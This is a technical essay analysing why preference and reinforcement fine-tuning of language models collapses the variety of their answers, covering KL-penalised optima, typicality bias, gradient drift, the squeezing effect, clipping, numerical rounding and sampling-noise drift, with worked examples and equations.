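$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

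They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. In one of their examples, a survey asks about the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose each of the four options. If the rewards reflect those shares and the reference policy gives each option equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ chooses the most popular option more than 99.99% of the time.

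They extend the argument to synonyms and expect the optimal policy to almost always choose the same one of two equally acceptable words. This overstates the effect if the words earn exactly equal reward, because the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Even with a 51:49 preference, the policy becomes nearly certain to choose one word only when the penalty is weaker than $\beta=0.1$.

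Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards the policy for being spread out (the entropy term) and for producing text that is likely under the reference policy (the cross-entropy term). The method gives the two terms separate strengths, $\tau$ for entropy and $\beta$ for cross-entropy, and the two-response optimum becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\,p^{1/\tau}.$$

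Standard RLHF and DPO set $\tau=\beta$. At $\tau=1$, a 51:49 human preference stays 51:49 if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. But the stronger entropy term, like any entropy bonus, also flattens the reference policy's own ratios. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, two tied responses that the reference policy splits 60:40 end up at about 51:49.

Setting both strengths to 1 would avoid this, but training would achieve much less. If the reference model gave two responses equal probability and 99% of people preferred the first, the second would still make up 1% of answers after training. Developers use small values of $\beta$ partly to eliminate such responses.

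Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on versions of the open model Mistral-7B, measuring the variety and quality of 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. A common way to get more variety from a DPO model is to raise its sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, but the text soon degrades. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature on all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. On six of them, it also beat every sampling method tested.

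The extra variety helped with hard mathematics. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions.

These results show that an entropy term can increase useful variety, but not what had reduced it, because the term would have increased variety whatever the cause. Slocum and colleagues also found that the best setting lay between DPO and proportional representation. One reason they suggest is that preference data is noisy, and they cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters. If much of that disagreement is random error, exaggerating the majority's preference removes some of the noise, as taking a vote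 would.

### Typicality bias

The gaps between equally good responses may also lean systematically in one direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

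$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

plus a noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real usefulness of a response, the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

To measure $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each response. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating, and computed each response's average log-probability per token under two base models. Under both models, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

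Each standard deviation by which one response was more typical than the other multiplied its odds of receiving the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. Moving the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below zero to one above raised the response's chance of receiving the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the regression used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, $\alpha$ was between 0.46 and 0.49.

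*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of bias, since good answers may simply be more probable than bad ones. Only the comparison with matched correctness addresses this problem, and only partly, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. A muddled answer is likely to be both less probable and less helpful, so some of the measured $\alpha$ may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

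Substituting this reward into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

When responses have the same true usefulness, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the optimum sharpens the reference distribution by raising it to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and renormalising. Suppose the reference policy gives three equally correct one-token answers in the ratio 6:3:1. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=1$, the most common answer's share rises from 60% to 72%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the power to 6.7 and the share to 99%.

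The one-token case matters because the study estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the entire response. For longer responses, the measured $\alpha$ can't be used directly in the exponent, so the effect on odds is a safer guide. A response one standard deviation more typical gets about 0.35 more reward, almost nine times the gap implied by a 51:49 preference. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of that response by about 33.

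Collecting more comparisons would not remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can favour conventional responses. More data shrinks the accidental gap in reward between two drinks that people like equally, but it only estimates a preference for familiar wording more precisely.

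### Reward model or optimisation strength?

The argument for attributing these losses to the reward model is that the optimum does not change the relative probabilities of responses with exactly equal reward, even under a very weak penalty. Typicality bias is the strongest evidence for this account, since it would mean that annotators reward familiarity the developer never asked for. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that this bias could drive mode collapse even with a perfect optimiser and a perfect reward model, because a reward model that is perfectly faithful to the annotators also reproduces their bias.

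Theoretical work on welfare also attributes part of the problem to the data. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies how far RLHF falls short of the best possible average benefit to users when users disagree. Earlier work had found that this shortfall could grow exponentially. Oko and colleagues show that, with clipped rewards, the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the reference policy produces, and is not inherent in the algorithm. However, they measure average benefit, which can be high even when a policy's responses vary little.

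Xiao and colleagues' argument assumes a perfect reward model, which supports blaming the strength of optimisation. If 51% of people prefer coffee, a reward gap of 0.04 is correct, and a better reward model would reproduce it. The choice of $\beta$ turns that gap into a 98:2 split. Slocum and colleagues' result supports the same account, because the exponent $1/\beta$ acts on preferences that the reward represents accurately. GX-Chen and colleagues also blame the objective, and add that entropy regularisation has the same exponential effect. An entropy term helps only if it is strong, and Slocum and colleagues note that the usual entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

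A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, compares two update rules under the same reward. Under PPO, a standard policy-optimisation algorithm, a policy choosing between pizza and cookies grows ever more likely to choose the slightly better option. Under an alternative rule, ACTDE, it settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies. In early tests on a small model playing the prisoner's dilemma, ACTDE learned mixed strategies while PPO collapsed to one action. This preliminary evidence suggests that the update rule, rather than the reward, causes the collapse.

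One objection to this second account is that matching the split in people's preferences may not serve them better. If each user gets one suggestion and the model has no information about them, always suggesting coffee pleases 51% of users, while splitting suggestions 51:49 pleases 50.02%. Collapse does more harm when a user asks repeatedly, when a researcher wants to know how opinion divides, or when the prompt contains clues about what the user likes.

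Neither account can be complete, because the optimum depends only on the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Which account fits better depends on whether the gap is accurate. If a 51:49 preference is accurate, only the optimisation strength is left to change. But if the gap comes from sampling error or a bias towards familiar wording, the reward itself is wrong, and a stronger penalty only limits the damage.

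How well a stronger penalty works depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. At $\beta=0.35$, with an even reference policy, a 51:49 preference produces a policy of about 53:47, while an 80:20 preference produces 98:2. A single setting can therefore keep nearly tied options close to even while enforcing strong preferences. Typicality bias is harder to contain, because at the same setting a one-standard-deviation advantage in familiarity turns an even split into 73:27.

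## Why does gradient training favour the likeliest of equally good answers?

Ordinary gradient training widens the lead of the most likely correct answer even when every correct answer earns the same reward. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would keep their proportions unchanged, so the widening comes from how training adjusts the policy. The policy learns from its own samples, which include common answers more often than rare ones, so training reinforces the common answers more often.

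### How a lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, express this as an equation. They reduce training to a single choice among complete answers, each with its own adjustable score, or logit, $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar r=\sum_k p_k r_k$ changes each logit at the rate

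$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)=p_i\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j.$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the correct answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the wrong answer D a probability of 0.50. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. Each sample of A gets the same reinforcement as a sample of B, but the policy produces A twice as often, so A's logit initially rises at 0.15 per unit of time and B's at 0.075, where time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The log-ratio of A to B therefore starts to grow at 0.075 per unit of time.

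For any two correct answers, the equation simplifies to $(p_i-p_j)(1-P)$, where $P$ is the total probability of a correct answer. Two answers that start out exactly equally likely stay that way, but otherwise the likelier one's advantage keeps growing as long as the policy produces wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues also used GRPO to train a policy to cross a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to the first goal and 7 to the second. The policy reached both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the first almost 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would have reached the second goal one time in six.

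The equation fits a language model only loosely. Any long text has a tiny probability, so a model with a separate logit for each text would hardly drift. The equation better describes single choices that determine the answer, such as whether the next word is "coffee" or "tea".

### Is the collapse exponential and inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that probability ratios diverge exponentially. For exact ties in their simplified setting, collapse is inevitable, but the ratios do not diverge exponentially.

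Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) study the same equation in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They prove that when two options tie for best, the likelier one's lead keeps growing, but they leave open whether it grows without limit. Two conserved quantities show that it does here. The first, from their proof, is the difference $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$, which stays constant when A and B have equal rewards. It is positive here, so B's logit can't rise above a fixed ceiling, and neither can C's. The second is the sum of all the logits, which stays constant because the rates $p_i a_i$ add up to zero. As training drives D's logit down without limit, some other logit must rise without limit, and only A's can. A's share of the correct answers therefore approaches 100%.

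*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same end point for GRPO's average updates. If two actions are exactly tied, the one that starts out likelier approaches a probability of 1, unless both start equally likely, in which case they stay that way.

The ratio of A to B does not grow exponentially, because the growth rate of its logarithm contains the factor $1-P$, which shrinks as the policy becomes more accurate. Late in training, A has nearly all the probability, so its logit rises at a rate close to D's probability. Because the sum of the logits is fixed, D's logit falls as A's rises, which makes D's probability roughly proportional to $e^{-2z_A}$. Solving $dz_A/dt\propto e^{-2z_A}$ gives $e^{z_A}\propto\sqrt t$. B's logit has levelled off by then, so the ratio of A to B grows with the square root of training time.

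| Time | Correct answers | Ratio of A to B | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 60% |
| 8.7 | 90% | 3.6 | 74% |
| 64 | 99% | 9.4 | 88% |
| 544 | 99.9% | 27 | 96% |

If the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.075, the ratio would have reached about $10^{18}$ by the last row. With $m$ wrong answers instead of one, the ratio eventually grows as $t^{m/(m+1)}$, which is slower than linear growth.

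Even slow divergence can do a lot of damage. At 99% accuracy, the policy in the table has an excess loss of 0.20 nats, about two thirds of the loss in the earlier collapsed 95:4:1 policy. The divergence may also slow down less with real algorithms. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards in a group, which makes the late drift about 2.6 times faster with groups of eight. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size, which also offsets some of the slowdown.

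Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when rewards differ, even slightly, every option with less than the maximum reward eventually disappears, however far ahead it starts. Sinha and colleagues are therefore wrong, in such cases, to describe a point of no return after which an early leader can only move towards a probability of 1. In an example by Li and colleagues, one action starts with a probability of 0.45 and a slightly better one with 0.05. The worse action gains at first, but the better one then overtakes it and eventually takes all the probability. Stopping training early would have favoured the likelier action over the better one.

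### Updates that leave ties alone

The drift depends on the update rule as well as the objective. The ideal training step of Huang and colleagues avoids it by multiplying the probabilities of tied answers by the same factor. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent also preserves the ratios between tied answers. It measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities, whereas the ordinary gradient uses the change in the logits. Each logit then rises at a rate of $r_i$, without the factor $p_i$, and the log-ratio of two answers grows at the rate $r_i-r_j$. The divergence is now truly exponential, but only between answers with different rewards. In the example, natural gradient ascent would reach 99% accuracy at time 4.6 with A, B and C still in the ratio 6:3:1. Because it maximises the same expected reward, Sinha and colleagues are wrong to claim that collapse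 occurs under any optimisation algorithm.

The natural-gradient rule is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads according to its fitness compared with the average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also describes GRPO in these terms, but it includes the softmax function's response to a change in the logits as part of fitness. This response depends on the current probabilities, so two answers with the same reward can have different fitness.

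A language model can't follow the natural-gradient rule exactly, because it has no separate logit for every answer to every prompt. Comparing that rule with the ordinary gradient still helps explain the drift. Maximising expected reward doesn't determine how to divide probability among equally good answers, but the ordinary gradient favours the likeliest one. Sinha and colleagues propose changing the objective by dividing each reward by the answer's probability, but a different update rule would also remove the drift.

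### What a KL penalty changes

According to Sinha and colleagues, their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return. A KL penalty makes the objective something else. It replaces each reward in the gradient with

$$\tilde r_i=r_i-\beta\ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)},$$

so two correct answers no longer have equal advantages once the policy has changed their ratio. The only point at which all the adjusted advantages are zero is the optimum derived earlier, where A, B and C are back at 6:3:1. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues say more cautiously that a KL penalty opposes collapse and softens its effects. For exact ties even this understates what it does, since any positive $\beta$ moves the end point from total collapse to the reference policy's proportions.

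The penalty's effect during training depends on its strength, $\beta$. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and the penalty term is zero, so the log-ratio of A to B begins to grow at 0.075 whatever the value of $\beta$. The collapsed policy is right 88.1% of the time and splits its correct answers 95:4:1. From there, with $\beta=0.5$, the next small update would lower the log-ratio at a rate of 0.11, bringing the probabilities of A and B closer together. With $\beta=0.001$, the log-ratio would still rise at 0.095.

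At that weaker setting, the gap between A and B would keep widening until about 99.99% of answers were correct. By then A would be about 80 times likelier than B, and the penalty would slowly start to narrow the gap. A training run of ordinary length could easily end before that. This may help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model, asked to pick 1 or 2, usually settled, despite a penalty, on the number it already favoured. It can't explain the run that settled on the other number, because the equations describe average updates. Reversing the favourite takes something else, such as luck in which answers the policy sampled.

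### The squeezing effect

Training also lowers the probability of bad responses, which can favour the most likely of the others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. When a gradient step of size $\eta$ pushes down a rejected response with probability $p_-$, it lowers that response's logit by $\eta(1-p_-)$. It also raises the logit of every other response $i$ by $\eta p_i$, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

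Suppose a model is choosing the next word, and the training step has a size of 1:

| | coffee | tea | water | juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| After pushing down "juice" | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| After pushing down "coffee" | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |

Lowering the probability of "juice" frees less than 0.04, but "coffee" gains almost 0.08. The rest of that gain comes from "tea" and "water", neither of which was rejected. Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single choice like this, the most likely of the other options always gains probability. They also find that the effect is stronger when the rejected option is already unlikely or the distribution is already concentrated.

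By contrast, pushing down the most likely word, "coffee", makes all three alternatives more probable and raises the entropy from 1.14 to 1.20 nats. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect on hard tasks, where a model is confident in wrong answers and rarely samples a correct one, so suppressing the errors scatters probability over the vocabulary. (The paper calls this "entropy collapse", although the entropy rises.) In both rows of the example, the ratio of "tea" to "water" still rises from 2 to 2.3, so a distinction that the reward did not target can grow sharper even as entropy increases.

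Direct preference optimisation is particularly prone to squeezing because it often uses responses collected in advance, which may be improbable under the model being trained. For each pair of responses, training raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one. At the first word where the two differ, the preceding text is the same, so the side effects on other words cancel. After that word, the contexts differ, and lowering the rejected response's probability can squeeze the alternatives to its words without an equal opposing effect from the preferred response.

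Ren and Sutherland tested the effect on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, the probability of almost every response they tracked fell, including rephrasings of the preferred response. To find where the probability had gone, they looked up the model's most likely next token at every position in the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning.

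To test this explanation, they fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down text that was already improbable. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four passes, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of an ordinarily trained model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. The slower fall in probability supports the squeezing explanation more directly than the win rates do, since extra fine-tuning could improve responses for other reasons.

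Squeezing can intensify as training continues. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO keeps making rejected responses less likely, and that squeezing is strongest when those responses are already unlikely. DPO weakens its updates once it has separated the two responses in a pair well. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that this safeguard is often too weak when the rejected response is already easy to tell from the preferred one. It therefore attributes the problem to oversized updates against rejected responses rather than to preference training itself.

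### Clipping and rounding

Some algorithms also limit how quickly a rare choice can become common. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of samples, and they use clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. Clipping depends on the ratio of each sampled token's new probability to its old one. If the token's advantage is positive, the algorithm stops reinforcing it once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$. If the advantage is negative, the algorithm stops suppressing the token once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$. Both $\epsilon$ values are often 0.2.

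With that setting, direct reinforcement can raise a token's probability from 1% to about 1.2%, or from 50% to 60%, before it stops. The upper limit never restrains a token that starts above 83%, because the token's probability would have to exceed 100% to reach it.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters for variety. Under simplifying assumptions, the change in entropy at a given token is

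$$\Delta H\;\propto\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big],$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$ and $L(a)$ is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. An upper limit that stops the second kind of update more often than the first tilts training towards lower entropy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2, which gives rare tokens more room to grow.

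Clipping also limits how much variety each round of updates can remove. Petrenko and colleagues show that if every ratio stays within the clipping limits, at least $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ of the entropy remains after one round. But losing 20% in each of ten rounds would still leave only about 11% of the original entropy.

Rounding can shift these limits in practice. Much training software stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. For a token with a probability of 1%, this format rounds the log-probability to the nearest 1/32, eight times coarser than for a token at 50%. The software then exponentiates the difference between two rounded numbers to get the ratio. Because the exponential function curves upwards, overestimates outweigh underestimates, and the average ratio is too high. Petrenko and colleagues found that tokens then hit the upper limit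 more often and the lower limit less often than with full precision. As a result, training stops reinforcing some rare good tokens too early and keeps suppressing others for too long.

DAPO's entropy had collapsed with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated apps. It rose quickly when Petrenko and colleagues stopped rounding the log-probabilities and trained in float16, a more precise 16-bit format. They suggest that low numerical precision may have caused some reported cases of entropy collapse.

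The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The average upward bias also looks too small to explain such a large reversal. If the rounding errors are independent, the bias is less than 0.01% for a token with a probability of 1%, compared with a clipping limit of 20%. Float16 also reduced the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, which may have mattered more.

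Reusing samples probably also contributes. In the same study, GRPO training removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy, while RLOO, a related algorithm that used each batch only once, removed considerably less.

### Interference between prompts

In the equations so far, a policy that answers a prompt perfectly has no reason to change its answers to that prompt any further. A real model continues to change, because training on other prompts adjusts the same parameters. To a first approximation, Ren and Sutherland write the effect of training on one example, $x_u$, on the predictions for another, $x_o$, as

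$$\Delta\ln\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ describes how the training example pushes the logits. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the two examples depend on the same parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is zero, training on one example does not affect the other.

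In a simple demonstration, training a network that recognises handwritten digits on a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on many questions raised the probability that it would answer one question with the preferred answer to another.

Barzdukas and colleagues show how strong this interference can be when one choice controls behaviour on many prompts. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model chose each role about half the time.

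They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%. On questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now answered almost everything as Alice. Training only on B produced the reverse result, and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma behaved the same way.

The experiment is artificial because the fine-tuning deliberately tied success on one set of questions to refusal on the other. But the result doesn't depend on the labels. In another version, the researchers removed the labels and used science questions and reading comprehension as the two sets. Training on reading comprehension doubled accuracy on that set from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on the science questions fell from 37% to zero.

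Ordinary models presumably have weaker links between prompts, such as the shared tendency towards formal replies in the earlier example. Where such a link exists, the drift on prompts with tied rewards may not slow as the model learns to answer them correctly, because the drift comes from training on other prompts that the model still gets wrong.

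## Can sampling noise alone remove distinctions?

Sampling noise can remove distinctions even when the reward favours no response and the average update is zero. Training estimates each update from a handful of sampled responses, so every update shifts the policy slightly in a random direction. These shifts cancel out on average, but they reduce the variety of the policy's responses, and later updates don't restore it.

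The cleanest test is to give every response a reward of 1. All responses to a prompt then belong to the same reward class, so any change in their relative probabilities is excess loss. This also removes the systematic pressure towards likelier answers, which operates only while the policy still gets some answers wrong.

### Updates that average to zero

Many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before they update the policy. Without a baseline, a constant reward of 1 reinforces whatever the policy happens to produce. Huang and colleagues call this iterative self-distillation, because the model keeps training on its own output. With step size $\eta$ and $m$ sampled responses, the parameters $\theta$ change as follows:

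$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_{\theta_k}(y_i).$$

The average of $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ over the policy's own responses is $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The update therefore leaves the parameters unchanged on average, which makes them a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Suppose a policy suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, with a separate logit for each. If it samples "coffee", a step of size 0.5 raises coffee's logit by 0.2 and lowers tea's by 0.2. If it samples "tea", the step lowers coffee's logit by 0.3 and raises tea's by 0.3. Tea appears less often but causes a larger change, so neither logit changes on average.

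| | Chance | Coffee's probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | | 60.0% | 0.673 |
| After sampling coffee | 60% | 69.1% | 0.618 |
| After sampling tea | 40% | 45.2% | 0.688 |
| Average after the update | | 59.5% | 0.646 |

Coffee's average probability hardly changes, and Huang and colleagues prove that the change shrinks with the square of the step size. But the average entropy falls by 0.027 nats. Entropy is concave here (its curve bends downwards), so a step towards an even split adds less entropy than a step away removes.

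Their theorem generalises this. If entropy is concave in the parameters along every step the update might take, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\pi_{k+1})]\le H(\pi_k)-\frac{\mu_k\eta^2}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F(\theta_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ measures how sharply entropy curves, and $\mathrm{Tr}\,F$, the trace of the Fisher information, is the total variance of the gradient from one sampled response. When both are positive, expected entropy falls at every step. The guaranteed decrease grows with the square of the step size and shrinks as the number of samples rises.

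The theorem's concavity condition doesn't always hold. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but training changes the parameters. For a choice between two answers, entropy is concave in the logits only while both probabilities are between about 18% and 82%. Starting from a 90:10 split, the same step of 0.5 slightly raises expected entropy, from 0.325 to 0.327 nats. The theorem alone therefore can't establish that entropy keeps falling until one answer is left.

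Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by running self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, for two passes through the GSM8K problems. They used plain gradient descent without a KL penalty, as the theory assumes, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of samples. Entropy fluctuated between steps but fell over the long run.

Entropy also fell in the long run when every response received a reward of −1. With this reward, training pushes down whatever the policy samples, and it samples common answers most often, so one might expect entropy to rise. But the average update is still zero, and reversing the sign of the updates doesn't reduce their variance.

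The coffee example shows how this can happen. The policy samples coffee 60% of the time, and a reward of −1 then raises entropy by 0.020 nats. It samples tea the other 40% of the time, and the same reward lowers entropy by 0.092 nats. Rises are more common than falls, but entropy falls by 0.025 nats on average. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where the less frequent falls were especially large.

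Sampling noise alone isn't enough to remove distinctions. The paper concludes, from a comparison with distillation from a fixed teacher, that the target must also move with the policy. When a model trains on samples from a frozen copy of itself, one batch may happen to mention coffee too often, but this doesn't change what the copy produces next, so later batches can correct it. In self-distillation, the next batch comes from the altered policy and can carry the excess forward.

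### The parallel with genetic drift

Population geneticists have long studied the same process. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation of a fixed-size population draws its genes at random from the previous one. A neutral variant, which neither helps nor harms its carriers, has the same expected frequency in every generation, but its actual frequency changes at random. Once no individual inherits the variant, it is permanently lost.

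*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that the parallel with genetic drift can be exact. It considers a corpus that is repeatedly replaced with text from a model fitted to the current version. If the model records only word frequencies and its output replaces the whole corpus each time, the corpus follows the Wright–Fisher model. Rare words are the most likely to disappear, even though nothing selects against them. With models that use longer contexts, phrases can disappear in the same way.

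An extreme form of self-distillation works in the same way. In each round, the trainer draws eight responses and sets the new policy's probabilities to their frequencies in that sample. One measure of diversity is the chance that two draws from the policy differ, $D=1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2$, which is 0.48 for a 60:40 split. Two draws from the new policy have a 1 in 8 chance of coming from the same sampled response, in which case they must match. Otherwise they come from two independent draws from the old policy, which differ with probability $D$. Expected diversity therefore falls to 7/8 of its previous value every round, and about 7% remains after 20 rounds. With 64 samples per round, 73% would remain.

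If a policy gives three correct answers, A, B and C, in the ratio 6:3:1, there is a 43% chance that C will be missing from the first eight samples, and then it can't return. Because each answer's expected probability never changes, its chance of being the only one left equals its original share (60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C). Averaged over many training runs, the policies would still give the answers in the ratio 6:3:1, even though each finished policy gave only one.

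Under neutral drift, a model sometimes settles on the option that was initially less likely. This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model once settled on the number it had not favoured, a result that average updates can't account for.

### Why small learning rates slow drift

Real updates move the policy only part of the way towards the sampled frequencies. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, expected diversity changes by a factor of

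$$1-\frac{\eta^2}{m}$$

per round. Full resampling with eight samples has $\eta=1$ and gives 7/8. With $\eta=0.1$, the policy loses only 2.5% of its diversity in 20 rounds, and it takes about 2,100 rounds to fall to 7%.

A smaller learning rate also slows learning from the reward. With a tenth of the step size, the model needs about ten times as many updates to learn as much, so drift for the same amount of learning falls to a tenth rather than a hundredth. Drift still falls because random errors partly cancel over many small steps, while the reward's effects add up. For a given amount of learning, drift therefore depends on the learning rate divided by the number of samples.

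### Drift in group-based training

*Rate or Fate?* analyses sampling noise in GRPO with groups of $G$ responses. Even with a perfect checker, the frequencies of answers in a group won't exactly match the policy's probabilities. The paper derives Wright–Fisher-type fluctuations whose size is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt G$, and treats them as separate from errors in the reward.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive the same kind of noise in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026). In their analysis, the noise disappears if the learning rate divided by the batch size approaches zero. They use the result to predict how correct answers fare under three methods:

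| Method | Average tendency among correct answers | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions | The likeliest answer takes over | Small deviations on the way to the same result |
| GRPO | Proportions stay the same | Proportions drift until one or a few answers remain |
| DPO | Probabilities become equal | Some answers may come to dominate by chance |

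The GRPO prediction depends on the paper's use of the natural gradient to describe training, under which only noise can change the proportions among correct answers. With the ordinary gradient, there would also be a systematic pressure towards the most likely answer, and drift would add to that pressure and occasionally reverse it.

The STaR prediction has a problem once the policy answers everything correctly. According to the paper's formula, the log-ratio of two correct answers still grows at the rate $p_a-p_b$. But the filter now removes nothing, so STaR becomes self-distillation, and the average update is zero if the model takes a single gradient step on fresh samples. The likeliest answer would have no systematic advantage, and drift from sampling noise would determine which answer the model ends up favouring.

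The prediction for DPO assumes that every answer is measured against the same reference level. DPO actually compares each response's probability with that response's own probability under the reference policy. If the paper's equation did the same, it would push the correct answers towards their reference proportions instead of equal probabilities.

Both papers add Wright–Fisher noise directly to the probabilities. In a policy with a separate logit for each answer, the noise affects the logits first. When the policy is nearly certain, a change in the logits hardly alters the probabilities. If one of two answers has a probability of 99%, the variance in its probability from one update is about 2,500 times smaller than in the Wright–Fisher model with the same step size. Drift can still make the rarer answer very unlikely, but the final decline is much slower than in genetics, and the answer's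 probability never reaches exactly zero.

### When the noise stops

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so a group with equal rewards causes no update. A constant reward would therefore leave the policy unchanged, unless something else in the objective moved it. Drift in self-distillation depends on the absence of a baseline like this average.

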